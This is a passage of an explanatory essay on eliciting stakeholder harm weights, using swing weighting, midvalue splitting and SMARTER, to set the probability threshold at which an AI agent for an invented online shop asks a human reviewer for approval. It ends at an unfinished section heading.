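# Eliciting harm weights from stakeholders to decide when an AI agent asks for approval

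## What harm weights do when an agent decides whether to ask

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by acting in other software. Given a goal, such as clearing a backlog of refunds, it works out the steps itself, which can include reading files, running commands, sending messages and changing records. It can take dozens of steps before anyone looks at the result. Some steps will be mistakes, and a few mistakes do lasting damage, so designers often make the agent send an approval request before certain actions and wait for a person to allow or refuse them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where an agent can read logs and documentation without asking but needs the user's approval before it submits any workflow.

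Asking before every action uses up the time the agent was supposed to save and makes the reviews worse. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users click approve by reflex. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review quality can fall when requests come too often or under time pressure. However, an agent that never asks will eventually do something that nobody can undo.

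To choose a point in between, someone has to judge how bad the possible damage is compared with a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and how bad one kind of damage is compared with another. Harm weights are the numbers that record those judgments. They come from stakeholders, meaning anyone who pays for the reviews, suffers the harms or is responsible for the agent. Elicitation means asking stakeholders structured questions to get the numbers.

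### An online shop and its agent

The example in this and later sections is an online shop whose agent handles refunds, prices, customer files and the servers. The shop and all its numbers are invented. The agent's mistakes can cause three kinds of harm, and its approval requests use up a fourth thing, the reviewer's time.

| Harm attribute | Scale | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Money loss | dollars | 0 to 20,000 |
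| Exposed customer records | number of records | 0 to 1,000 |
| Outage | hours offline | 0 to 10 |
| Reviewer time | hours | 0 to 100 |

A harm attribute is one kind of harm with a measurable scale, and its range runs from the best to the worst level that people consider when they give weights. The four scales have no common unit, so nobody can tell from the table whether losing 500 dollars is worse than exposing five customer records, or whether preventing either is worth an hour of a reviewer's time.

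The shop needs one unit for all of them, and the reviewer-minute (one minute of the time of the person who answers approval requests) is convenient because the time spent on requests is already measured in minutes. Dollars would also work. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, calculated the cost of human review by multiplying total review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. This method puts a dollar value on asking, but not on a harm such as exposed records, which has no hourly rate.

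### The approval rule

Suppose the agent is about to act. Let p be the probability that the action goes wrong, H the weighted harm if it does, R the weighted review time, and c the share of errors that the reviewer stops. If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is p × H. If it asks, the shop pays for the review every time and still suffers the errors that slip past the reviewer, so the expected cost is R + p × (1 − c) × H. Asking is cheaper when

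R + p × (1 − c) × H < p × H,

which simplifies to

p × c × H > R.

Dividing both sides by c × H gives the approval threshold, R/(cH). The agent should ask whenever p is above it.

Now suppose the agent prepares a file of 50 customer records for a supplier, and the address may be wrong. The shop judges one exposed record to be as bad as 60 reviewer-minutes (swing weighting, covered in its own section, is one way to get such a figure). The harm of a misdirected file is then H = 50 × 60 = 3,000 reviewer-minutes. A review takes 3 minutes and, for simplicity, catches every error, so R = 3 and c = 1. The threshold is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that error rate, reviewing 1,000 files takes 3,000 minutes and prevents, on average, one misdirected file, whose harm is also 3,000 minutes.

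An agent that gets 995 addresses in 1,000 right has an error rate of 0.5%, which is above the 0.1% threshold, so it should ask. If the shop had put the harm of an exposed record at 6 reviewer-minutes, the threshold would be 1% and the same agent should send the file unreviewed. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the threshold doubles, to 0.2% in the original case, because the review prevents half as much harm. If an action could do no more than 3 reviewer-minutes of harm, the threshold reaches 100% and asking is never worth the reviewer's time.

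The derivation leaves out the good actions that a reviewer wrongly refuses, and it counts only the minutes spent on the review. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who answers questions from several agents, with separate penalties for interrupting that person, for the time an answer takes and for the delay to the task. A shop could add all of these to R, which would raise the threshold.

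The share c also assumes a reviewer who checks the agent's proposal and misses some of its errors. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) covers a different case, where a junior model can hand its task to a more reliable senior model that also makes errors. When the junior has no further step costs, it should hand over if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the senior's reliability, γ the cost of handing over and L the loss from an error. With the shop's γ/L of 0.1% and a senior that is right 99% of the time, the junior should hand over only when its own error probability exceeds 1.1%, which is eleven times the threshold for a perfect reviewer.

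A more serious omission is that the rule treats each action separately. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) assume that the expected harm of an unreviewed action grows with the share of other actions left unreviewed, because errors feed into later steps. Without that effect, their model gives the rule above, which is to review everything if expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise nothing. In one of their illustrations with the effect included, the harm per action is 0.8 of the review cost. The simple rule would call for no reviews, but the policy with the lowest cost reviews 92% of actions.

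The threshold should also not apply to some actions. The same book points out that a law may require human review of a decision regardless of cost. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that act without an explicit instruction, makes a similar point about permission. It treats permission as a fixed limit on what the agent may do, because a large enough benefit could outweigh it if it were just another cost. The weights apply within such limits.

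### Adding up several harms

A misdirected file harms the shop on one attribute. A botched price update might lose 400 dollars and take the shop offline for an hour, and then H has to combine the two. The usual way is the additive model: total harm is the sum, over all attributes, of weight times value,

H = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ).

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i. The value function vᵢ converts this level into a score from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst level in the range). The weight wᵢ measures how much the whole range of attribute i matters relative to the whole range of another attribute.

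If the value functions are straight lines, the shop's figure of 60 reviewer-minutes per record already implies a pair of weights. Exposing the full range of 1,000 records is as bad as using 60,000 reviewer-minutes, and the full range of reviewer time is 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes. Records therefore get ten times the weight of reviewer time, say 10 against 1. The file of 50 records scores 0.05 on its range and contributes 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to total harm. A 3-minute review scores 0.0005 and contributes 0.0005. The threshold for asking is 0.0005/0.5, or 0.1% again.

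If the shop had written 100 and 10, or 1 and 0.1, the threshold would have been the same, because the top and bottom of the fraction would have changed by the same factor. Only the ratios of weights matter, so people only have to say how bad a leak is compared with something else on the list, not how bad it is in absolute terms. Changing one weight alone does move the threshold. For example, halving the weight on records doubles it.

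Harms can be added up only if people's preferences have a certain structure. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, illustrates the problem with buying a house. Extra space is valuable to a buyer who paid little and has money left for parties, but to one who paid a lot it just means more cleaning, so space cannot be given a fixed number of points. In the shop, a leak may be worse during an outage, when staff cannot warn the customers whose records have escaped, and a plain sum would understate the harm. Sometimes another formula fits better. Health economists, for example, multiply length of life by quality of life, since extra life of zero duration has no value however good the health.

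Because the approval rule multiplies H by a probability, it assumes that a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harm is exactly as bad as a certain harm one-thousandth as large. Morton distinguishes value, which is based on how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, from utility, which is based on choices between gambles. Morton regards utility as the right tool when outcomes are uncertain, but concedes that many people find questions about gambles confusing. The difference between value and utility probably matters little for small, frequent losses. But if one large leak could close a shop, its agent might reasonably ask for approval more often than the rule recommends.

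These ideas come from multi-attribute utility theory, which took its standard form in the 1970s. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that a person whose choices between gambles are consistent behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out when a utility function over many attributes can be split into one function per attribute plus a few scaling constants. Simply adding the per-attribute functions requires the strongest condition. For example, suppose one coin toss leads to either both a leak and an outage or neither, and another leads to either a leak alone or an outage alone. Each harm has a 50% chance in both tosses, so anyone whose utility is a plain sum must find the tosses equally bad, but many people would not. In a 1977 article on social decision-making,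 the psychologist Ward Edwards set out a procedure simple enough for public officials, who rated the importance of each attribute directly instead of choosing between gambles.

### Where agent designs get their weights

Most practical advice on approval requests in 2026 sorts actions into classes and uses no weights. In Huang and Zhou's design, fixed rules first block dangerous actions, then allow low-risk ones, and the rest go to a human. The design sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds scope, the agent's confidence, cost and novelty to these criteria, and recommends always referring irreversible actions, such as sending an email, to a person. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action, from reading data to creating further agents. *The 2026 Singapore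 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends choosing the points for human decisions according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

Such classes are easy to apply and audit, and they may be good enough for a first version of an agent. But they contain unstated trade-offs. The rule "always ask before sending an email" sets an approval threshold of zero, whether the email is a newsletter with a typo or contains a file of 50 customer records. If a typo does the shop as much harm as losing 2 reviewer-minutes, a 3-minute review to prevent it is a waste even when the typo is certain.

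Other designs do put numbers on harm. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer that multiplies the probability that an action fails by a consequence score between 0 and 1, then picks the response with the lowest expected loss, which may be to go ahead, run a check, try the action in a sandbox or ask a human. The consequence score starts from a fixed severity for each tool, based on facts such as whether the tool can write data or move money, and is then adjusted for the size of the action. In simulation, 7.02% of task runs ended with a harmful side effect, against 14.75% for a gate that used the same amount of computing but ranked actions by failure probability alone. This is good evidence for including harm in the decision, but it doesn't show whether the severities are right, because the simulator also generated the consequences. The experimenters also chose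 the constant for approval, which assumes that approval leaves only 4% of errors (c = 0.96 in the notation above).

The price of a person's attention tends to stay open as well. Tang and colleagues score an agent by its benefits minus the costs of interruption, questions, faulty execution and lost privacy, each with its own free weight, and advise researchers either to fix the weights in advance or to report the costs separately. In Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limits of one to three questions per task cut the cost to users' attention by 36 to 73% while agents kept 86 to 94% of the task reward. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much reward a user would give up to be left alone. Because this differs between users and is unknown in advance, the paper reports a break-even price: users who value their attention more highly than that should prefer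 the agent that asks less. (The limits covered optional questions only, and confirmations that a shop's policy required were exempt.)

If nobody supplies a ratio of error cost to labour cost, the language model's decisions imply one anyway. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a well-calibrated agent minimises cost by escalating to a human when its probability of being correct falls below 1 − (labour cost / error cost), which is the approval rule with a perfect reviewer. They then had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, gave them a hint with a stated accuracy, and let them act or escalate. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53%, and GPT-5-nano at about 91%. Under the formula, GPT-5-mini treats an error as roughly twice as costly as a human's time and GPT-5-nano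 as roughly eleven times as costly, a fivefold difference between two models from the same company that had no instructions about cost.

Models can learn to apply a stated ratio between the harm of an error and the harm of escalating, at least when someone tells them how accurate they are. When the prompt said that an error was four times as bad as escalating, and GPT-5-mini had room to reason, the share of its choices that were optimal under that ratio rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. A smaller model trained on worked examples of the calculation got almost every case right, including cases from a dataset not used in training. The experimenters chose the ratio of four themselves.

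Darapaneni and colleagues say that their parameters, including the harm per unreviewed action, "are not estimated anywhere". *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. It studies agents that rely on stored facts, such as a delivery address saved sixty days ago. Wang and colleagues fitted three of their loss weights, for a failed task, a wrong recipient and a broken policy, to training data from a simulated environment. When they raised only the size of the possible loss, the share of cases the agent checked rose from 0% to 62.8%. But this kind of fit can only recover losses that the simulator already scores, and the paper notes that these exclude reputational damage and delayed effects. The paper asks people who set the loss function by hand to document and audit it, because it encodes "whose costs count and how much". In the shop,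 for example, the owner pays for the reviewer's 3 minutes, but the 50 exposed records belong to customers.

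## Describing different harms on scales that can be weighted

Before the shop's owner or one of its customers can say how much a leak matters, they need to agree on what they are comparing. Someone has to list the harms, choose a scale for each, and fix the best and worst level on it. In the examples below, some of these choices change the approval threshold by a factor of about two.

### Which harms go on the list

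People are bad at producing the list from memory. *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis* (Morton and Fasolo, 2009) describes experiments in which people listed only about half as many objectives as they could recognise as relevant on a ready-made list. So the shop should start from a checklist, for instance its past incidents and customer complaints.

It's also easy to count the same harm twice. If a leak leads to a fine, the fine belongs under money loss, but a stakeholder who also has the fine in mind when judging exposed records will count it again. *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for officials from the UK Department for Communities and Local Government, gives a useful test. A drug company that is unsure whether a drug's commercial value and the medical need it meets are separate criteria can imagine two drugs with the same costs and earnings, one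 of which meets a greater need. If the company prefers that drug, it values medical need beyond the money. The shop owner can likewise compare two mistakes that each cost 5,000 dollars, fines included, only one of which exposes customer records. If the owner thinks the leak is worse, exposed records belong on the list, and their weight should cover only the harm beyond the lost money.

The manual recommends keeping the list short (typically six to twenty criteria) and dropping any criterion on which all the options do equally well, but warns that later options may differ. An agent will face later options, so the shop should keep outages on the list even if nothing the agent did this month could have caused one.

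### Natural and constructed scales

Records, dollars and hours have natural scales because anyone can count them, but a count may not reflect how much a harm matters. A thousand email addresses and a thousand home addresses with order histories both count as 1,000 records, although most customers would mind the loss of the second set much more.

Some harms have nothing to count. If the agent writes to customers, it can insult or falsely accuse them, and the shop then needs a constructed scale, which is a short ladder of described levels:

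| Level | Harm to a customer's dignity |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A rude or confusing message |
| 2 | A false accusation of fraud, seen only by the customer |
| 3 | A false accusation of fraud, also sent to other people |

Two people reading about the same incident should put it on the same level, but they probably wouldn't if the levels were "minor", "moderate" and "serious". When several people do the rating, the Department for Communities and Local Government manual suggests giving them example cases with scores.

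The level numbers are only labels, so level 2 need not be twice as bad as level 1. An analyst can get scores by asking for fractions. Morton asks people to imagine that their house has moved overnight from the outer zone of a city to the centre, then that it has moved only to the middle zone, and to give their happiness in the second case as a fraction of their happiness in the first. An analyst could similarly ask the shop's owner how bad levels 1 and 2 are as fractions of how bad level 3 is. The owner might say 0.05 for level 1 and 0.4 for level 2.

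People who dislike putting numbers on feelings can use a method called MACBETH, which lets them describe each difference in words, from "very weak" to "extreme". Software then works out scores that fit the answers. Morton and Fasolo summarise research in which more numerate people found numbers easier, while people who were less numerate and more verbally fluent found words easier.

### Local and global ranges

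A local range runs from the best to the worst level among the options at hand. A global range runs between levels fixed in advance, usually the best and worst that are likely to occur in decisions of that kind. For a single choice, such as which of three offices to rent, a local range is convenient because people only have to judge those options. The UK manual notes that global ranges require extra judgments about the extremes and make weights harder to construct, but they can accommodate new options.

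An agent's options keep changing, and a local range changes with them. Suppose that in the morning the agent chooses between actions that could expose 0, 5 or 20 records. On a local range, 20 records score 1. In the afternoon it considers sending a file of 500 records, and now 500 records score 1. If the shop kept the morning's weight on records, it would treat a leak of 500 as no worse than a leak of 20. It could ask stakeholders for a new weight before every decision, but that would take more of their time than the approval requests. With a global range of 0 to 1,000 records, stakeholders give the weight once and 20 records always get the same score. They need to see the range when they give the weight, because people tend to give an attribute much the same weight whatever its range.

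The top of the range should be the worst harm the agent can cause. The shop's 1,000 records is a sensible limit if its software stops the agent from exporting more than 1,000 at once. Otherwise the range has to reach the size of the whole customer database, which will crowd the leaks that stakeholders can picture best into a small part of the scale.

The bottom of each scale should be no harm at all. Morton recommends setting "do nothing" at zero whenever more than one option can go ahead, so that the score for two options together equals the sum of their separate scores. An agent takes many actions a day and the shop bears the total harm, so setting zero at the least harmful option available that morning would give the wrong total.

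### From levels to scores: midvalue splitting

The levels between the two ends also need scores. The earlier calculation used a straight line, on which 50 of 1,000 records score 0.05. According to the UK manual, straight lines are good enough for many applications, but not all. In its example of office space, extra area adds little once there is enough room. Leaks may be similar, since even a small one forces the shop to investigate and apologise.

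Midvalue splitting finds the shape of the curve by asking for halfway points. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, set out the standard procedure, which would go like this for exposed records:

1. Give 0 records a score of 0 and 1,000 records a score of 1.
2. Ask the owner for a number such that a leak growing from 0 to that number is as bad as a leak growing from that number to 1,000. More exactly, the owner should be willing to spend the same number of reviewer hours to prevent either increase. Suppose the answer is 300. Then 300 records score 0.5.
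3. Split each half in the same way. Between 0 and 300 the owner picks 100, which scores 0.25. Between 300 and 1,000 the owner picks 600, which scores 0.75.
4. Check the answers. Going from 100 to 300 should be as bad as going from 300 to 600, since each step is worth 0.25. If the owner disagrees, they revise the 300.
5. Plot the five points and join them.

On this curve, 50 records score 0.125. If the full range is still as bad as 60,000 reviewer-minutes, the misdirected file does 7,500 reviewer-minutes of harm instead of 3,000, and the approval threshold falls from 0.1% to 0.04%. An agent that misdirects one file in 2,000 (0.05%) could send it without asking under the straight line, but would have to ask under the curve.

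The owner's curve is worth rechecking because it flattens, making the first 100 exposed records as bad as the last 400. Morton and Fasolo describe studies in which people offered similar sums to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 wildfowl, probably because feelings do not grow in proportion to numbers. The curve may fairly describe the shop's embarrassment, but it would be hard to justify to the last 400 customers, whose records each count for less.

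The answer of 300 may also depend on how the analyst asks. The analyst normally starts by suggesting a value ("would 200 be about halfway?") and changes it until the person agrees. Sun and colleagues tested whether people's answers shift towards the suggestion, an effect known as anchoring. They asked 320 people in six European countries to imagine renting a flat, with rents from 700 to 1,500 euros and commutes from 5 to 20 kilometres. One group saw low suggestions for the halfway rent (860 euros, then 1,020) and another saw high ones (1,340, then 1,180), then everyone gave their own figure. On a scale where 0 is the lowest rent and 1 the highest, the average halfway rent was 0.42 after low suggestions and 0.49 after high ones, a gap of about 56 euros. For commutes the averages were 0.40 and 0.45. The check in step 4 doesn't catch this, because people build the rest of the curve around the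 shifted midpoint.

The shift also affected the overall scores. Each participant had earlier adjusted a third flat until they judged it exactly as good as two others that scored 0.5, so its calculated score should also have been 0.5. Instead, it averaged 0.52 after low suggestions and 0.59 after high ones. It averaged 0.54 among people who saw no suggestion, so anchoring was not the only source of error.

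The experiment tested two remedies: making no suggestion, and making both a low and a high one, in either order. For rent, these groups averaged between 0.43 and 0.46, which falls between the low and high groups. The evidence on commutes is weaker. The differences among the five groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and people who saw both a low and a high suggestion averaged 0.39 or 0.40, no higher than those who saw only low ones. Nobody knows a person's "true" curve, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the middle answers are more accurate, only that they depend less on one extreme suggestion. Since making no suggestion worked about as well as making two, the shop may as well make none.

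The shop should probably not send the questions as an online form, though. Sun and colleagues had to drop 84 of their 440 recruits because their halfway points were outside the range or all identical.

### Value and utility

In midvalue splitting, the owner compares leaks that definitely happen, but the approval rule deals with leaks that probably won't happen. Analysts use lotteries to elicit a utility function, which, unlike a value function, also includes the person's attitude to risk.

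Suppose the owner must choose between a certain leak of some number of records and a coin toss between no leak and a leak of 1,000. The toss has an average score of 0.5 on the value curve, the same as a certain leak of 300 records, so an owner who is neutral about risk would find the two equally bad. A more cautious owner might accept a certain leak of up to 450 records to avoid the toss, even though that leak scores higher on the value curve, at 0.625. This owner's utility function gives 0.5 to 450 records instead of 300, which makes mid-sized leaks count for less relative to the worst one.

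Lottery questions confuse many people, so a shop could reasonably use value functions for every harm and add a lottery question only for harms that could threaten its survival.

### When harms make each other worse

The additive model needs two conditions, which Sun and colleagues state for value functions. Under mutual preferential independence, a person's preferences over any group of attributes do not depend on the levels of the rest. Under difference independence, the gap in value between two levels of one attribute stays the same whatever the levels of the others. The UK manual's practical test is whether you can score the options on one criterion without knowing their scores on any other.

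Suppose the agent takes the shop's servers offline, including the system that detects leaks, and also sends a customer file to the wrong address. Nobody notices the leak until the servers are back, and by then someone has used the data. The owner prefers no leak to a leak whether or not there is an outage. But a leak adds more harm during an outage, so difference independence fails.

A multiplicative model can handle this. For two harms it is

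H = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + k w₁w₂v₁v₂,

where k is positive if the harms make each other worse, negative if they overlap, and zero if they simply add up. One more question gives k. Suppose the worst leak alone scores 0.5, the worst outage alone scores 0.3, and the owner judges the two together to be a quarter worse than their sum, which makes 1. Then k × 0.5 × 0.3 must be 0.2, so k is about 1.33. A leak and an outage that are each halfway up their value functions then score 0.45 together, where the additive model would give 0.40.

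For more than two harms the general form is

1 + kH = (1 + k w₁v₁)(1 + k w₂v₂) … (1 + k wₙvₙ).

The multiplicative form has a single k, so if leaks and outages make each other worse, leaks and money losses must do so too. The shop could avoid this by using that form only for leaks and outages and adding the other harms as before.

The UK manual offers two simpler fixes. The first is to merge the dependent criteria into one. For example, the shop could replace "records exposed" with "records exposed times hours until the customers are warned", and let the outage attribute cover only lost service. The second is to set a minimum standard that every option must meet. If the agent is not allowed to touch customer files while leak detection is down, the bad combination becomes much rarer and a plain sum may be good enough. The second fix seems better for an agent because it is easy to enforce in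 software and nobody has to estimate k.

### Dividing a harm gives it more weight

Since a home address is more sensitive than an email address, the shop might split exposed records into separate attributes for email addresses, home addresses and order histories. This is reasonable, but it will probably raise the total weight people give to leaks.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the attributes of three objectives, which they divided into three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker with those that derive weights from judgments of whole options than with those that ask about one attribute at a time. Weber and colleagues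 think that details make a harm more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose a different mechanism. People start by giving every item in a group the same weight, then adjust towards what they really think, but not far enough. Suppose the owner, on full reflection, would give records 50% of the total weight and reviewer time 5%, the ten-to-one ratio used earlier, but moves only halfway there from equal weights. With four attributes, each starts at 25%, so records end at 37.5% and reviewer time at 15%, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. With records split in three there are six attributes. Records then start at 50% in total and stay there, while reviewer time starts at 16.7% and ends at 10.8%, a ratio of about 4.6 to 1. For a file that contains all three kinds of data, the approval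 threshold falls by almost half, although the owner's opinion of leaks has not changed. (In this case the split happens to bring the ratio closer to the owner's real view. If records had deserved no more weight than reviewer time, it would have moved the ratio further away.)

Jacobi and Hobbs use their model to estimate and correct the bias. An organization without an analyst could ask for the weight of records as a whole, ask separately for the weights of the three kinds, and discuss any difference. It should also pay attention to who writes the list of harms, because a security team that names six kinds of leak and one kind of outage tilts the weights toward leaks.

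### Trade-offs hidden in severity tables

A severity table saves the trouble of separate scales by describing several kinds of harm side by side at each level. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used one in a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see each other's answers and may revise their own. The 272 experts rated the risks from AI that they knew about, out of a list of 24, by spreading 100 percentage points over five severity levels. The table covers ten areas of harm, and the four highest levels include these entries:

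| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Data of up to 1,000 people | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Data of up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of more than 1 million people | Authoritarian takeover |
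| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy | Global democratic collapse |

Harms on the same level get the same score, so each row of the table implies trade-offs between them. The bottom of the "severe" level equates about 100 casualties with 100 million dollars, or 1 million dollars each. The top equates 1 million deaths with 10 billion dollars, or 10,000 dollars each. It seems unlikely that anyone meant to value a death a hundred times less at the top of the level than at the bottom. The shop's harms are much smaller, and its worst leak (1,000 records) and worst money loss (20,000 dollars) both count as "minor". If the shop used this table, it would treat them as equally bad before any stakeholder had said so.

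The mean severity scores that Saeri and colleagues report imply another trade-off, because averaging on a scale from 1 to 5 treats every step between levels as equally large. An even chance of a negligible outcome (1) or a catastrophic one (5) is then as bad as a certain "substantial" outcome (3). This means that a 50% chance of more than a million deaths counts the same as a few dozen certain casualties.

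Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that entries on the same level may not be equivalent and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong beside 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. They tested the table on six experts and raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" from 10 billion to 100 billion dollars because some risks already cause more than 10 billion dollars of damage a year. This left a loss of 50 billion dollars without a level. They also warn that small changes to the table could move individual risks across their reference line, a 10% probability of catastrophe. In their business-as-usual scenario, 18 of the 24 risks reached that line.

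The table's ten areas also didn't cover harm to AI systems themselves, which was one of the 24 risks. Experts were instructed to adapt the column on human and civil rights. They found this difficult, and the study's main figures leave out the resulting ratings.

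## Swing weighting

In a severity table, the people who write the table decide how the harms trade off. Swing weighting leaves that to the stakeholder. A swing is the change of one attribute from its worst level to its best while the others stay fixed, and the stakeholder scores each swing against the one they value most. The standard procedure, which Troffaes and Sahlin (2017), in *Imprecise Swing Weighting for Multi-Attribute Utility Elicitation Based on Partial Preferences*, trace to a 1986 book by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards, would go like this for the shop:

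1. The analyst asks the owner to imagine the worst level of everything at once. The shop has lost 20,000 dollars, exposed 1,000 records, been offline for 10 hours and used 100 hours of a reviewer's time.
2. The owner may move one attribute to its best level, and chooses the records. That swing gets 100 points.
3. The owner says which swing they would choose next, and so on. The order is outage, money, reviewer time.
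4. The owner scores these swings against the 100. Outage gets 60, which means that undoing it would be worth 60% as much as undoing the leak. Money gets 30 and reviewer time 10.
5. The analyst divides each score by the total, which is 200.

If sᵢ is the score of attribute i, its weight is

wᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

| Attribute | Swing | Score | Weight | Harm in reviewer-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
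| Exposed records | 1,000 to 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 60 per record |
| Outage | 10 hours to 0 | 60 | 0.30 | 3,600 per hour |
| Money loss | 20,000 dollars to 0 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.9 per dollar |
| Reviewer time | 100 hours to 0 | 10 | 0.05 | 1 per minute |

The last column assumes straight-line value functions. A hundred hours is 6,000 minutes, so one reviewer-minute adds 0.05/6,000 to total harm. One record adds 0.50/1,000, which is 60 times as much. The earlier sections use this ratio as their figure of 60 reviewer-minutes per record.

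The owner ranks the swings before scoring them because people repeat their rankings much more reliably than their ratings, according to *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024), which advises UK officials. A later section describes how a group can follow the same steps.

### Reading the weights back

Few people can tell whether 0.05 is the right weight for reviewer time. The analyst should therefore turn the weights into statements that the owner can reject:

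- Keeping one customer's record from leaking is worth an hour of review.
- Preventing an hour offline is worth 60 hours of review.
- An hour of review is worth about 67 dollars.

The owner can check the last statement against the payroll. If a reviewer costs the shop 40 dollars an hour, 100 hours cost 4,000 dollars. That is a fifth of the money range, so reviewer time should score 6 rather than 10. One record would then be as bad as 100 reviewer-minutes, and the approval threshold for the file of 50 records would fall from 0.1% to 0.06%. The owner may have a good reason to stay at 10, for instance if the reviewer is also the only person who can repair the servers.

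Another check comes from Pape (2020), in *Prioritising Data Items for Business Analytics*, who used swing weights to decide which data a company's personnel department should collect. If two smaller swings score 33 and 67, making both improvements should be as good as making the one that scored 100. In the shop, the three smaller scores add up to exactly 100. The owner should therefore find the leak of 1,000 records as bad as a 10-hour outage, a loss of 20,000 dollars and 100 hours of review all together. If the owner would much rather have the other three than the leak, their scores are too high. (Or the harms interact, and the additive model is wrong.)

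### Why "how important is privacy?" has no useful answer

The privacy weight of 0.50 applies only to a swing of 1,000 records. Suppose the shop changes its software so that the agent can never export more than 10 records. The worst leak would then be as bad as 600 minutes of reviewer time, which is a tenth of the reviewer-time range, so privacy should score 1 if reviewer time scores 10. Privacy would go from the largest weight to the smallest, even though the owner cares about each customer as much as before.

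Suppose the analyst asks only how important privacy is, and the owner says "more than anything else" and gives it 100. If this score is applied to a range of 10 records, one record is as bad as 6,000 reviewer-minutes, or 100 hours. The agent would ask for a 3-minute review to avoid a 0.05% chance of exposing a single record.

The Government Analysis Function says that weighting criteria by their names alone is "not a valid approach". Its example is safety, which people tend to weight heavily even when the best and worst options hardly differ on it. Pape makes a similar point about payroll. Every company needs to pay its staff correctly, but most already do, so there is little to gain from improving payroll.

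Showing people the range only partly solves the problem, as the section on range insensitivity explains. But without a range, the owner and the analyst may picture leaks of quite different sizes without noticing.

### SMART, SMARTS and SMARTER

In 1977 Ward Edwards published the procedure known as SMART, the simple multi-attribute rating technique. The respondent gives 10 points to the least important attribute and scores the others upward from there. Riabacke, Danielson and Ekenberg (2012), in *State-of-the-Art Prescriptive Criteria Weight Elicitation*, report criticisms that SMART ignores the attributes' ranges and that the same person can give quite different answers on two occasions because the scores have no upper limit.

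*SMARTS and SMARTER* (Edwards and Barron, 1994) accounts for the ranges by having respondents score swings, the last S in SMARTS, instead of importance alone. This keeps the exercise short and gives the weights a meaning. According to *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare*, combining SMART with swings takes 2(n − 1) questions for n attributes, so six for the shop, and needs no software. The same review rates the risk of bias as moderate to high, partly because each score builds on the one before, so one bad answer can distort the rest.

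SMARTER needs only the ranking of the swings. If the respondent ranks N attributes from 1 (most valuable swing) to N, the weight of the attribute in position i is

wᵢ = (1/N) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/N).

Rank-order centroid weights are the average of all sets of weights that fit the ranking. With four attributes, this equals the average of the extreme sets (1, 0, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0, 0), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). For the shop, the weights are 0.52 for records, 0.27 for outage, 0.15 for money and 0.06 for reviewer time, which makes one record as bad as 50 reviewer-minutes.

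SMARTER's figure of 50 is close to 60 only by luck. If the owner had scored the swings 100, 90, 80 and 70, one record would be worth about 9 reviewer-minutes. With scores of 100, 20, 10 and 1, it would be worth 600. SMARTER gives 50 for any scores with this ranking. If the shop added a fifth harm and ranked it somewhere in the middle, SMARTER's figure would rise to 68.5, even though nobody had changed their mind about records or reviewers.

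Other formulas turn the same ranking into different weights. The simplest uses weights in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1, which makes a record worth 24 reviewer-minutes. In *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (2023), Danielson describes simulations in which the SMARTER formula picked the truly best option more often than this one did. Danielson also points out that SMARTER favours the top-ranked attribute, sometimes overwhelmingly, and prefers a newer formula (which Danielson helped to develop).

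These simulations test whether a formula finds the best of several options, and a ranking is often enough for that. An approval threshold is harder to set because it depends on the ratio of a harm's weight to the weight of reviewer time. A ranking barely constrains that ratio, so I think SMARTER is a poor choice here unless the shop only wants a first draft.

### Comparing smaller swings

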